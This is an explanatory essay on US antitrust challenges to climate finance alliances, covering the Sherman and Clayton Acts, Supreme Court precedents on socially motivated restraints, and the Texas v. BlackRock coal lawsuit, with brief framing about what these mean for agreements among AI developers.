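# Antitrust Challenges to Climate Finance Alliances and Their Lessons for AI Safety Agreements

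## The climate alliances and the antitrust rules they met

From 2017 onward, banks, insurers and asset managers in many countries joined climate alliances, groups of financial firms that publicly commit to shared climate goals. Most promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions connected with their loans, investments or insurance policies to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals from the atmosphere would balance any remaining emissions. Republican state attorneys general and members of Congress argued that these firms were competitors and that some of their alliances were illegal cartels. By the end of 2025, several alliances had shrunk or closed.

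The central question in the dispute is whether competitors can safely agree to restrain themselves for a goal that half the political system rejects. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same question. They are direct rivals, politicians disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and the 2026 proposals for an agreed slowdown would have them hold back the product they compete to sell.

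### What the members signed

Members of a climate alliance can make four different kinds of promise. They may accept a shared target, with the same number or date for everyone, or each may promise to set a target of its own choosing. Investors may promise to engage jointly with companies, meaning that several shareholders ask the same oil or steel producer to change. Or firms may promise only disclosure, the publication of figures and plans. The big alliances combined these promises in different proportions, which matters because an antitrust court examines exactly what the competitors agreed on.

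Climate Action 100+ consisted mostly of joint engagement with companies. Investors launched it in December 2017 for five years and later extended it to 2030. Its *Signatory Handbook* (2023) puts its membership in June 2023 at more than 700 investors with $68 trillion under management. They asked selected companies among the world's largest corporate emitters for board-level accountability for climate risk, emission cuts consistent with the Paris Agreement (the 2015 climate treaty), and better disclosure and a "transition plan" for reaching the company's targets. A lead investor for each company wrote a yearly plan with objectives, arranged meetings, and named ways to escalate if the company did not act. The signatory statement contained no emissions target for the investors' own portfolios.

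Members of Climate Action 100+ kept control of their own votes, and the initiative said it made no collective decisions about buying, selling or voting shares. But it flagged certain shareholder votes and expected lead investors to report afterwards how and why they had voted, where the law and their own policies allowed. In its second phase, the initiative moved its focus from corporate disclosure to carrying out transition plans. This is legally riskier to ask for, because a transition plan may require a coal company to mine less coal, while publishing emissions data costs it little.

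The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative covered the managers' own portfolios. Its *Leading Asset Managers Commit to Net Zero Emissions Goal* (2020) announced 30 founding firms with over $9 trillion in assets. All of them supported net zero by 2050, but each chose what proportion of its assets to manage in line with that goal, so a manager could start small. Each promised to review the proportion at least every five years, with a view to reaching 100%. According to Professional Pensions' *COP26*, managers also promised a stewardship strategy for engaging with companies, with "a clear escalation and voting policy" that each firm wrote for itself. All of these commitments depended on what clients had asked for and on fiduciary duty, the manager's legal duty to act in its clients' interest.

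The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative's membership and assets peaked at different times. Directors' Institute's *Initiative for Net Zero Asset Managers Reaches $66 Trillion AUM* reports more than 290 managers with over $66 trillion in assets around the end of 2022. Membership rose to more than 325 in 2024, according to ESG Post's *NZAM relaunches with 250+ asset managers after revising climate commitment*, but the initiative itself put the assets of its roughly 315 signatories at only $57 trillion. Vanguard, one of the largest asset managers, had left in late 2022, which probably explains much of the drop.

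The banks had the most detailed rulebook. Forty-three banks, with $28.5 trillion in assets according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2021), founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on April 21, 2021. Near its peak, the alliance listed 145 banks in 44 countries with $74 trillion in assets, or 41% of the world's banking assets. By signing the alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), a bank promised to align its lending and investment with net zero by 2050, set targets for 2030 or sooner, and report progress every year. The first targets were due within 18 months, and within 36 months the bank's targets had to cover all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, including coal, oil and gas, power generation and cement.

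Every bank in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance shared the 2050 date, the 1.5°C warming limit, the timetable and the list of sectors. The alliance's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) also required targets to cover any client earning more than 5% of its revenue from thermal coal mining and coal power. But each bank chose its own climate scenario, calculation method and policies for meeting its targets. It could also choose between a target for absolute emissions and one for emissions intensity, meaning emissions per unit of output such as a kilowatt-hour. This last choice matters for the cartel charge because a bank can meet an intensity target while financing more electricity, provided the electricity is cleaner. It is therefore hard to read such a target as a promise to reduce anyone's output. An absolute target for coal is much easier to read that way.

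Eight European insurers and reinsurers, among them AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021. By January 2023 it had 29 members with around 15% of world premium volume, according to Slaughter and May's *Net-Zero Insurance Alliance (NZIA) launches Target-Setting Protocol*, and the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2023) counted 30 members that May. Members aimed to reach net zero by 2050 across the policies they underwrote. The alliance's protocol offered five types of target in three categories: emissions, client engagement, and insurance for the energy transition. A member had to adopt at least one type by July 31, 2023, and one from each category a year later.

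The insurers' launch announcement contained both sides of the later argument. In it, UNEP FI (2021), the UN body that convened the insurers' and the banks' alliances, stressed that each company would decide how to reach the objective. The announcement also quoted Mark Carney, the UN climate envoy who chaired the umbrella group for the net-zero alliances, predicting that the insurers would "make underwriting contingent on underlying companies having credible net-zero transition strategies." An insurer that decides this alone is making a business choice, but if thirty insurers decide it together, a company without such a strategy may be unable to get insurance.

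### How binding the promises were

None of these commitments was an enforceable contract, and the alliances stated this explicitly in writing. The banks' guidelines contain the word "shall" on nearly every page, but define it as "mandatory, on a comply-or-explain basis", which means that a bank makes reasonable efforts to meet the requirement and otherwise publishes an explanation.

Under the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023), however, the secretariat checked each bank's public reports 18 months after signing and every year after that. A bank that fell short had to agree on a plan and a timeline, with an extension of up to six months if it had a reasonable explanation. After that, the steering group, made up of twelve banks and one UN representative, could declare the bank "inactive" for up to six months and finally remove it from the list of signatories, which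 was the heaviest penalty. No bank could lose a client or pay a fine to its rivals for missing a target. Still, a plaintiff's lawyer would point out early that the people judging a bank were largely its competitors.

The founders knew about the antitrust risk from the beginning. Before the launch, the insurers explained in UNEP FI's *UN-convened Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (2021) that outside lawyers were helping to design the alliance and its commitment so that both would comply with antitrust law. Members also promised not to disclose competitively sensitive information, S&P Global reported. When the banks revised their guidelines in 2024, they added language stressing that each bank acts independently. BusinessLIVE's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024) described this as partly an effort to avoid lawsuits that Republican officials had threatened.

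Twenty-three state attorneys general had already called antitrust disclaimers "meaningless" in a letter to the insurers dated May 15, 2023 (Kentucky Attorney General, 2023). They argued that what counts is the agreements competitors enter and the actions they take under them. A related alliance of asset owners had defined "shall" as binding for the purposes of the alliance but subject to each member's unilateral decision. The attorneys general replied that every party to a contract can choose to breach it.

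They are largely right on the narrow legal point. US law does not require an enforceable contract for an agreement to be illegal; an informal understanding is enough. But showing that the insurers agreed on something does not establish what they agreed to do. Promising to publish a target of one's own choosing is different from promising to stop insuring coal mines, and most of the legal argument about the alliances concerns how far a court can infer the second promise from the first.

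### The antitrust rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law passed in 1890, prohibits agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. A bank that decides on its own to stop lending to coal mines does not violate Section 1, whatever its motive, but five banks that agree to stop may well violate it. Because conspirators seldom put their agreements in writing, courts can infer one from parallel conduct, but only alongside further circumstances, which lawyers call plus factors. A plaintiff would offer circumstances such as regular meetings and a common rulebook.

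Once there is an agreement, a court has to decide how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, the court condemns a class of agreements without weighing their justification. Two cement makers that fix a common price, for example, have broken the law even if the price is fair. The rule can also apply to an output restriction, an agreement among competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would, because reducing supply raises prices about as reliably as fixing them does. Some group boycotts are illegal per se as well. The attorneys general relied on Supreme Court decisions of 1959 and 1968 that treated boycotts by competitors this way. In 1985 and 1986, the Court narrowed that category mostly to cases in which firms with market power try to cut a competitor off from something it needs to compete.

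Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harms to competition against benefits case by case. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The defendants may then show a benefit to competition, but the plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendants could have achieved it with less restraint, or that the harm outweighs it. If small hardware stores buy their stock jointly to get better prices, for example, a court would ask whether the savings make them stronger competitors or whether the arrangement lets them squeeze suppliers and stop competing with each other. These cases take years and require many economists, and plaintiffs rarely win them, so the choice of rule often nearly decides the case.

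The attorneys general argued that the insurers' targets amounted to conditions on insurance contracts, that alliance members had the market power to enforce them, and that costs would rise for energy companies and then for their customers. By their account, an insurer that chose an overall emissions target had to pick a cut of between 34 and 60% by 2030. This shared minimum is the strongest part of their case. The boycott charge is weaker, because an insurer could meet an engagement target by pressing its clients to adopt climate plans, without dropping any of them. Firms with 15% of world premiums also do not obviously control any market, though their share of a specialised line such as reinsurance could be much higher.

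A good purpose does not exempt an agreement from the statute, and this was not a partisan position. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, told Congress in 2022 that there is no "ESG exemption" to the antitrust laws, according to Debevoise & Plimpton. ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance factors that investors use to choose and oversee companies.

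The other important statute is the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 7 bans acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition. It is usually applied to mergers, but it also covers partial stakes, and in 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to du Pont's 23% holding in General Motors. The section exempts stock that the buyer holds solely for investment and does not use, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition. This exception protects a pension fund that owns 3% of each of two rival coal miners and does not try to influence their output.

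Joining a climate alliance can make it harder for an asset manager to rely on Section 7's exception for stock held solely for investment. An index fund owns shares in nearly every listed company, including competitors, and can ordinarily describe itself as a passive investor. Once its manager joins a group that asks those competitors to cut emissions, a plaintiff can argue that the fund no longer holds the shares solely for investment. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large managers, partly under Section 7. *BlackRock, Vanguard Accused of Antitrust Violations by Texas* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reported that the states accused the managers of using their shares in coal companies to push down production. Banks that only lend and insurers that only write policies acquire no stock in doing so, so they face much less risk under Section 7 and are exposed mainly under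 Section 1.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these laws. The Justice Department brings civil suits and, for plain cartels, criminal charges, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. The Federal Trade Commission brings only civil cases, mainly to obtain orders that stop the conduct. State attorneys general can sue under federal law independently of both agencies, either for the state's own losses as a buyer or on behalf of its residents, and most can add claims under state antitrust statutes. Private plaintiffs can sue if the violation injured them in their business or property. Federal law generally limits damages to those who bought directly from the violators, but many states also let buyers further down the supply chain recover, which matters when the alleged harm is higher household electricity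 bills.

A friendly federal administration can decline to prosecute an alliance, and its agencies can publish guidance on what they will tolerate, but neither step stops a state from suing on its own. *Antitrust and Sustainability*, a July 2023 Columbia University report by Hearn, Hanawalt and Sachs, concluded that coordinated state action would leave firms with risks that are difficult to mitigate even if federal agencies offered safe harbors, meaning rules that shield specified conduct. It found European competition agencies considerably more permissive. No state had yet sued the financial alliances when the report was published.

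Successful plaintiffs who claim damages receive three times their proven loss (treble damages), and private plaintiffs also recover their lawyers' fees. Liability is joint and several, so a plaintiff can collect the entire sum from any one defendant. A defendant that pays has no right of contribution, meaning it cannot make the other members of the conspiracy reimburse it for their shares. The Supreme Court declined to create such a right in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* in 1981.

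Suppose coal buyers prove in court that three asset managers caused them a loss of $100 million. The award is trebled to $300 million. If two of the managers settled before trial for $20 million each, the court subtracts that $40 million from the trebled award, and the third manager owes the remaining $260 million, even if it held the fewest shares and attended the fewest meetings. Every defendant therefore has a reason to settle before the others. A member also cannot judge its risk by its own conduct, since it may have to pay for damage the whole group caused. By contrast, a member could leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance by giving the secretariat one week's notice.

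## What precedent says about agreements made for a social goal

The climate alliances were formed to prevent serious harm, and their members would make that argument in court. American courts have heard similar arguments for half a century from engineers, dentists, lawyers and universities, who all said they had agreed to limit competition for the public's benefit. The resulting decisions are the best evidence of how much weight courts give a good motive when competitors have made an agreement.

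### Engineers, dentists and lawyers

The most important of these decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers, who design bridges, office buildings and factories for a fee. Its code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss the price. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

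When the Justice Department sued in 1972, the Society admitted the ban and defended it as a safety measure. It argued that careful testing and calculation cost money, so engineers who had to compete on price would skimp on them, and people would eventually get hurt. The trial court ruled against the Society without deciding whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that the trial court did not need to decide it.

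Under the rule of reason, the Supreme Court explained, judges may consider only how an agreement affects competition, not every reasonable argument a defendant might raise. Congress had already decided, by passing the Sherman Act, that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and the Court counted safety among the qualities that improve when buyers can choose. It therefore called the argument that bidding was dangerous a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The justices also noted that the ban could prevent shoddy work only by keeping fees up, which the statute forbids.

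The Court also refused to exempt dangerous products. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and exempting all such products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court said an industry that thinks competition is too risky should ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives had done.

The ruling still allowed any engineer to refuse to bid, as long as the decision was the engineer's own. In a footnote, the justices also mentioned that lower courts had upheld some safety-related limits on marketing, provided these did not harm competition and were incidental to protecting the public. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, did not want to forbid every professional ethics rule that reduces competition overall.

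The Indiana Federation of Dentists made a narrower version of the safety argument. Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the least expensive adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to send x-rays with their claims. The Federation forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The Federation argued that an x-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis, and that insurers who relied on one would refuse to pay for care that patients needed.

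In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to provide a particular service that customers wanted. They argued, as the engineers had, that customers would make dangerous choices with the information it gave them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. It said the agreement might have been saved by a benefit to competition, such as making a market work more efficiently or providing goods and services, but it found no such benefit.

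The dentists' factual case was also weak. They could not identify any patient harmed by an insurer's review, and one of the Federation's founders had told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money." The Department of Justice had suggested in the government's reply brief that the Court could resolve the matter on this lack of evidence alone, without deciding how to treat claims about the quality of health care. The justices also rejected the defence on the law, so a later defendant with much better evidence would still have to overcome the legal holding.

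The defendants with the most sympathetic cause were about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented people too poor to hire their own. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. The mayor was sympathetic but said the city had no money for a raise. On September 6, 1983, about 90% of the lawyers who regularly did this work stopped taking new cases. Within ten days, officials were convinced that the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35.

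The Federal Trade Commission's administrative judge wanted to drop the case because higher pay would attract more lawyers and give defendants better representation, and concluded that "there was no harm done". The Commission disagreed, pointing out that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Commission against lawyers who had boycotted for higher rates. Justice Stevens was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that the raise had improved the defence of poor people, and that without a boycott there would have been no raise at least until Congress amended the federal law that capped the rates. He still ruled against the lawyers, writing that it was not the Court's task to judge "the social utility or political wisdom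 of price-fixing agreements."

The majority applied the per se rule, so the Commission did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power. The majority compared price fixing to stunt flying over a crowded area, which a state can ban without proving that a particular pilot endangered anyone. Three of the nine justices would not have condemned the boycott automatically.

### Colleges, and products that need rules

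The Court faced a harder problem with college football, because teams have to agree on some things to play each other. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sports, limited how many football games its members could show on television. Under the plan for 1982 to 1985, no college could appear more than six times in two years. The NCAA had enforced an earlier limit in 1951, when the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all its home games. The NCAA declared Pennsylvania a member in bad standing, the four colleges due to play there refused to come, and Pennsylvania gave in.

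In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Board of Regents* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the NCAA's television plan for college football because it limited output and fixed prices. Courts usually condemn both practices automatically under the per se rule, but the Court declined to apply that rule because competing colleges must agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players, to have a game to sell. The Court extended this reasoning to the rule against paying athletes. That rule gave fans more choice by helping to distinguish college football from the professional game. Colleges also had to adopt it jointly, since a college that did so alone might soon be unable to compete on the field.

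Supporters of sustainability agreements make a similar point. Hearn and colleagues report that companies in fashion and agriculture complain of a "first mover disadvantage", because the first firm to clean up its production may have higher costs than its rivals. The football precedent only partly supports their case. The Court accepted that fans were getting a product they valued and could not otherwise have had. A clothing company would have to show that its customers get something comparable, but a smaller contribution to global warming benefits everyone, whether or not they buy the clothes.

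By 2021 the NCAA was defending its pay rules against athletes who had challenged its limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. According to Sports Litigation Alert's *NCAA V. Alston*, the association accepted that its members had a buyers' monopoly over the athletes' labour and that its limits harmed competition. But it asked for a more lenient test than the rule of reason, arguing that amateurism served the goals of higher education.

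In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Supreme Court refused to grant "special dispensation" to restraints that serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition", a passage the law firm O'Melveny highlights. The vote was 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog, so the three liberal justices of the time agreed with the six conservatives.

The NCAA's amateurism argument still had some success. The trial judge had accepted that some fans prefer college sports partly because the players do not earn professional salaries, and had left in place the limits on pay unrelated to education. The athletes did not ask the Supreme Court to remove those limits. In *A Miser's Rule of Reason*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp ranks *Alston* among the most significant rule of reason cases in history, for what it does and does not do. The lesson for the climate alliances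 is that amateurism helped the NCAA only as a feature that customers like, not as a social ideal.

A group of universities came closest to winning by citing a social purpose, in *United States v. Brown University*, which the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided in 1993. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to award financial aid based only on need, not merit. Each spring they met to discuss students whom several of them had admitted and agreed on how much each family should pay. The Justice Department called this price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled, and MIT lost at trial.

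The Third Circuit agreed that the arrangement was commercial and affected price, but it sent the case back because the trial judge had dismissed MIT's justifications too quickly. MIT argued that the agreement spread limited aid money over more poor students, which let them choose among colleges they could not otherwise afford and improved everyone's education by making the student body more varied. MIT therefore claimed to be widening people's choices, unlike the engineers and dentists, who had wanted to protect customers from their own. The appeals judges did not accept altruism as an excuse, but MIT's altruistic aims made them less certain that the agreement was harmful and so more willing to have the whole case heard.

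The MIT case is the best precedent for a climate alliance, but it is weaker than it looks because the parties settled before a second trial, and no court decided whether the benefits MIT claimed outweighed the loss of competition. Congress gave the universities more secure protection in 1994 by passing a limited antitrust exemption for need-based aid, but let it lapse in 2022.

### Boycotts and lobbying

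Competitors have much more freedom when they are trying to change the law. In the 1950s, a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for legislation that would hurt the trucking business. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even when the only purpose is to damage a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this protection, known as the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, also applies to lobbying executive officials.

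Thirty banks can legally join together to ask Congress to outlaw loans to coal mines, but they might break antitrust law if they agree to stop making such loans themselves. The law treats lobbying differently because an elected legislature makes the decision, and voters can punish legislators for a bad one.

The Washington lawyers tried to use this doctrine, since they too wanted legislation. The Supreme Court disagreed because in *Noerr* any restraint of trade would have been the result of a new law, whereas the lawyers had used a restraint of trade to get one. It repeated a warning from *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that if every sincere effort to influence the government were immune, firms could cut their output together and say they were doing it to "spur legislative action". A halt in lending meant to push Congress to pass a carbon tax would run into this problem, as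 would a pause by AI developers meant to bring about regulation.

*Allied Tube* was about safety standards. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980, it was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit, who said the plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by four votes. When a plastic producer sued, the steel makers claimed *Noerr* protection, arguing that the association was practically a legislature.

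The Court disagreed. The association's members were unelected, and they included companies with money at stake. The steel companies were liable for the harm the standard itself caused in the market, as distinct from harm caused by laws based on it. But the justices said that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure for setting them keeps biased members from controlling the result. An alliance that writes a standard should therefore pay close attention to who votes on it.

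Boycotts by people who are not competitors have done better in court. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants in 1966 to press demands for equality and racial justice, and the merchants sued them for their losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

Two years earlier, in *Missouri v. National Organization for Women*, the Eighth Circuit had protected a boycott closer in form to the climate disputes. The women's group had persuaded other organisations not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. Missouri's attorney general sued under the Sherman Act over business lost by the state's hotels and restaurants. The court ruled that Congress had not meant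 the Act to cover a political boycott that was aimed at legislation and whose participants did not compete with the businesses they hurt.

Members of a climate alliance could argue that a bank gives up income when it turns away a coal company, while the Washington lawyers wanted higher pay. The Supreme Court did rely on that difference in 1990, stressing that the Mississippi boycotters "sought no special advantage for themselves." But those boycotters were also consumers, and banks are rival sellers withholding what they sell. No Supreme Court decision protects competitors who boycott at their own expense, so a bank would be unwise to count on this argument. The alliance's public statements are much safer, because the Court said that the lawyers' publicity, arguments and lobbying were fully protected and that only their joint refusal to work was illegal.

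### One bank pledge, written two ways

These decisions are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. A social aim does not excuse a restraint on competition, but it can count if the defendants restate it as a benefit to competition, such as better quality, wider choice or a product that would not otherwise exist, and prove that benefit. Companies are attempting this, according to Hearn and colleagues, who say that "sustainability gains" are becoming the new "efficiency gains".

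Suppose ten competing banks make 60% of all loans to coal mining companies, and they pledge not to make any new loans to coal mines after 2030. They have agreed to withhold a service from a class of customers, so the states would cite the Washington lawyers' case and ask for the per se rule. The banks would answer that they are not refusing loans to get a higher interest rate, and that the Court judged the dentists' joint refusal under the rule of reason. The banks have a fair chance of winning that point.

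The banks would still need to show that the pledge benefits competition, and a benefit to the climate does not count. They have the same problem as the engineers, because the pledge slows global warming only if coal companies get less credit or pay more for it. The banks might argue that coal loans are becoming risky, but each bank can act on that without consulting the other nine. They might also argue that depositors want a bank with no coal loans, but one bank can offer that alone, and if all ten do it, depositors have less choice. Perhaps their best defence is that other lenders would make the loans instead and coal companies would hardly notice. That might win the case, but it would also mean that the pledge would do little to slow global warming.

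Now suppose the ten banks agree only on a disclosure format. Each keeps lending to whomever it likes, but all of them calculate their borrowers' emissions by the same method and publish the results in the same format. The banks would be supplying information, whereas the engineers and dentists violated antitrust law by withholding it from their customers. Investors could compare the banks, which they could not do while each bank used its own method, and no bank can create a common format alone. The banks could defend the agreement on these grounds without mentioning the climate, and they would probably win.

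Banks that agree only on a reporting format could still run into antitrust trouble. If they used the tables to check who was keeping an unwritten promise to cut coal lending, the format would become evidence of that promise. If they wrote the method to make a rival outside the group look bad, they would be repeating what the steel companies did. Most real pledges fall somewhere between a shared reporting format and an agreement to cut lending. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, for example, shared an end date and a reporting timetable but set their own targets. The Texas suit over coal output instead concerns shareholders' influence on the producers themselves.

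Another difficulty is that the costs of a coal pledge would fall on coal companies and electricity customers, while the benefits would go to everyone on earth, including people not yet born. European competition agencies have begun to count some benefits to people outside the affected market, according to Hearn and colleagues. American courts have been much more reluctant to do so. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a benefit in one market can offset harm in another, because the athletes had not pressed the point.

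### Larger dangers

None of these cases involved a claimed risk of global catastrophe. The worst outcome anyone described to the judges was probably the collapse of a bridge or building. The Supreme Court did not weigh an enormous danger against competition in any of these cases, and in the engineers' case no court determined whether the danger was real.

The reasoning in that case does not depend on the size of the harm, which is the main argument for applying it to a catastrophe. If judges are poorly placed to decide whether bidding makes bridges unsafe, they are no better placed to evaluate a climate model or a forecast about AI, and Congress can grant an exemption at any time. The argument against applying it is that the Court trusted competition to produce safety because buyers care about safety and can shop for it. That is plausible for a client commissioning a bridge, but much less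 plausible when most potential victims are not customers and nobody would be left to learn from a mistake.

A defendant could try to recast this as an argument about competition by saying that no market survives a catastrophe. In the football case, the NCAA made a similar argument on a smaller scale, that its television limits kept the teams evenly matched. The appeals court read this as a claim that "competition will destroy the market" and rejected it as contrary to the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court then accepted that some markets need agreed rules to exist at all, but it still struck down the limits. A lawyer defending an agreement against a catastrophic risk would cite the Supreme Court, while the states would cite the appeals court. A trial judge would most likely follow the engineers' case and tell the defendants to take their argument to Congress.

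## What the Texas coal lawsuit has established

The engineers, dentists and lawyers in those cases had restrained their own trade. In *Texas v. BlackRock*, a group of states makes the less familiar claim that three shareholders agreed to make companies in another industry produce less. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest investment managers, on November 27, 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. Two more states joined in January 2025. The states have not yet had to prove their claims at trial, but they have won a ruling that lets most of the case continue and have settled with Vanguard. BlackRock and State Street dispute whether they could owe damages for higher electricity bills.

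### How the states explain the price of coal

The states' theory starts with the three managers' shares in the same nine publicly traded coal producers, including Peabody Energy and Arch Resources. According to the allegations described in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the managers together owned between 24.94% and 34.19% of seven of the companies, and 10.85% and 8.30% of the other two. BlackRock was allegedly the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine. None of the managers came close to controlling a company alone. Individual stakes ranged from 1% to 15%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Paxton Suit Against Blackrock, Vanguard Is All Hat and No Cattle*, an opinion article whose title refers to Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who led the suit.

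The states then turn to the climate alliances. BlackRock and State Street joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020, and all three managers joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in 2021. The states quote the managers' promise to vote and engage with companies in line with an ambition of net zero "for all assets under management". They also cite a document in which the initiative's partner organisations said they expected signatories to stop supporting any company expanding coal production. A car maker can cut its emissions by changing what it builds, but the states argue that a coal company can realistically do so only by mining less, so a promise to press for lower emissions is in effect a promise to press for less coal. They give little weight to the fact that each manager chose for itself how much of its portfolio to manage toward net zero.

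According to the states, the asset managers then acted on their pledges. BlackRock voted against directors at several of the coal companies, or withheld its votes, because it said the companies lacked adequate climate disclosures or targets. State Street did much the same. Vanguard announced that it might vote against the directors responsible if a company's strategy did not account for the Paris Agreement, and it met with the management of at least four of the coal companies between 2021 and 2023.

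Finally, the states say that between 2019 and 2022 the average price of thermal coal, the kind that power plants burn, rose by 25.5% while the listed companies' output fell by 19.2%. They describe a similar pattern in the narrower market for coal from the southern Powder River Basin in Wyoming, where the price rose by 21.2% and the listed companies mined 18.2% less. Privately held companies there, in which the three managers owned no shares, mined 6.1% more. This comparison is the best evidence in the complaint, because private and listed mines in the same basin faced the same prices, weather and regulators. Shareholder pressure could explain the difference, but so could differences in the mines' costs or debts.

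The choice of market matters because a group of firms can raise prices only if buyers have few alternatives. The nine companies mine less than half of all American coal, according to Bloomberg Government, so a national cartel is hard to believe. Their share of a single basin could be much larger, and switching may be expensive for a power plant designed for that basin's coal. The managers have not yet challenged either market definition, but they still can.

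The states rely on both main antitrust statutes. Under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, they challenge the managers' holdings in competing coal companies and allege that the managers used those shares to reduce competition. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, they allege that the three managers agreed to push down coal output, and further agreed to make the coal companies reveal their future production. Besides damages and civil penalties, the states asked for an injunction that could require the managers to divest, or sell, shares. Divestiture is a serious threat to an index fund, which is meant to own every company in its index.

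### The managers' answer

The managers describe themselves as passive investors who buy coal shares because the shares are in an index. They say they publicly reserved the right, when they joined the alliances, to act independently according to their clients' wishes and their legal duties. They also point out that they behaved differently from one another. Vanguard never joined Climate Action 100+, and no one alleges that it voted against a director at any of the nine companies. BlackRock and State Street often disagreed about which directors to oppose.

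The defendants' best factual point may be that they never instructed coal companies to cut output. The votes described in the ruling were about disclosure and targets, and a company can publish better figures while mining as much coal as before. The states do allege that Vanguard told coal executives it expected lower output. But the example the ruling quotes comes from Vanguard's dealings with foreign coal companies, one of which said it expected to reduce its exposure to thermal coal. At a hearing on June 9, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle questioned whether pressure for more detailed climate disclosures was enough to keep the suit alive, according to *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, Law360's running list of its reports on the case.

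BlackRock also argues that it had no motive. The Deep Dive's *Texas Takes Wall Street Titans To Court Over Alleged Coal Cartel* quotes its statement that the idea of investing in companies to harm them "defies common sense." This does not quite answer the states, who claim that the scheme made coal companies richer. S&P Global reports that, according to the states, Peabody's profits rose by 853.9%, or $1.59 billion, while its production fell by 25.5%. BlackRock would do better to argue that its funds also own nearly everything else, including electric utilities and factories that lose money when coal is expensive, so it would gain much less from a coal cartel than an investor who owned only coal mines.

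The managers have other explanations for the fall in coal production. BlackRock told the court in September 2025 that production fell because coal-fired power plants had been buying less for years. S&P Global (2025) also judged that the original complaint largely ignored market, regulatory and investment factors. The price of Powder River Basin coal had stayed between $8.50 and $10 a ton for years before rising above $26 in November 2021. S&P Global attributes that spike to a "meltdown" in rail service that kept producers from delivering their coal. The price fell below $15 by March 2022 and then settled at about $12, still well above its old range. The rail disruption therefore explains the peak better than the later price, although ordinary inflation must account for part of the lasting increase.

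The two sides also disagree about which year to measure changes in output from. Suppose a company mined 100 million tons in 2019, 75 million during the pandemic in 2020, and 81 million in 2022. Its 2022 output was 19% lower than in 2019 but 8% higher than in 2020. The states prefer 2019 because it was the last normal year, and the managers prefer 2020 because coal had been declining for decades and nobody should have expected a full recovery. Most of the pledges, votes and meetings the states cite came after the pandemic had already reduced output, so the alleged agreement can at most explain why production failed to recover.

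The fund industry supported the managers. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, filed a brief on March 24, 2025. The same day, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group for banks, brokers and asset managers, asked to file its own. SIFMA's *State of Texas, et al. v. BlackRock, et. al* (2025) framed the issue as whether passive investors could violate Section 7 "simply because" they owned shares in competing companies. Both groups were worried about far more than coal. If owning shares in competing airlines, banks or drug makers were illegal in itself, the cheapest way for ordinary people to invest would be threatened.

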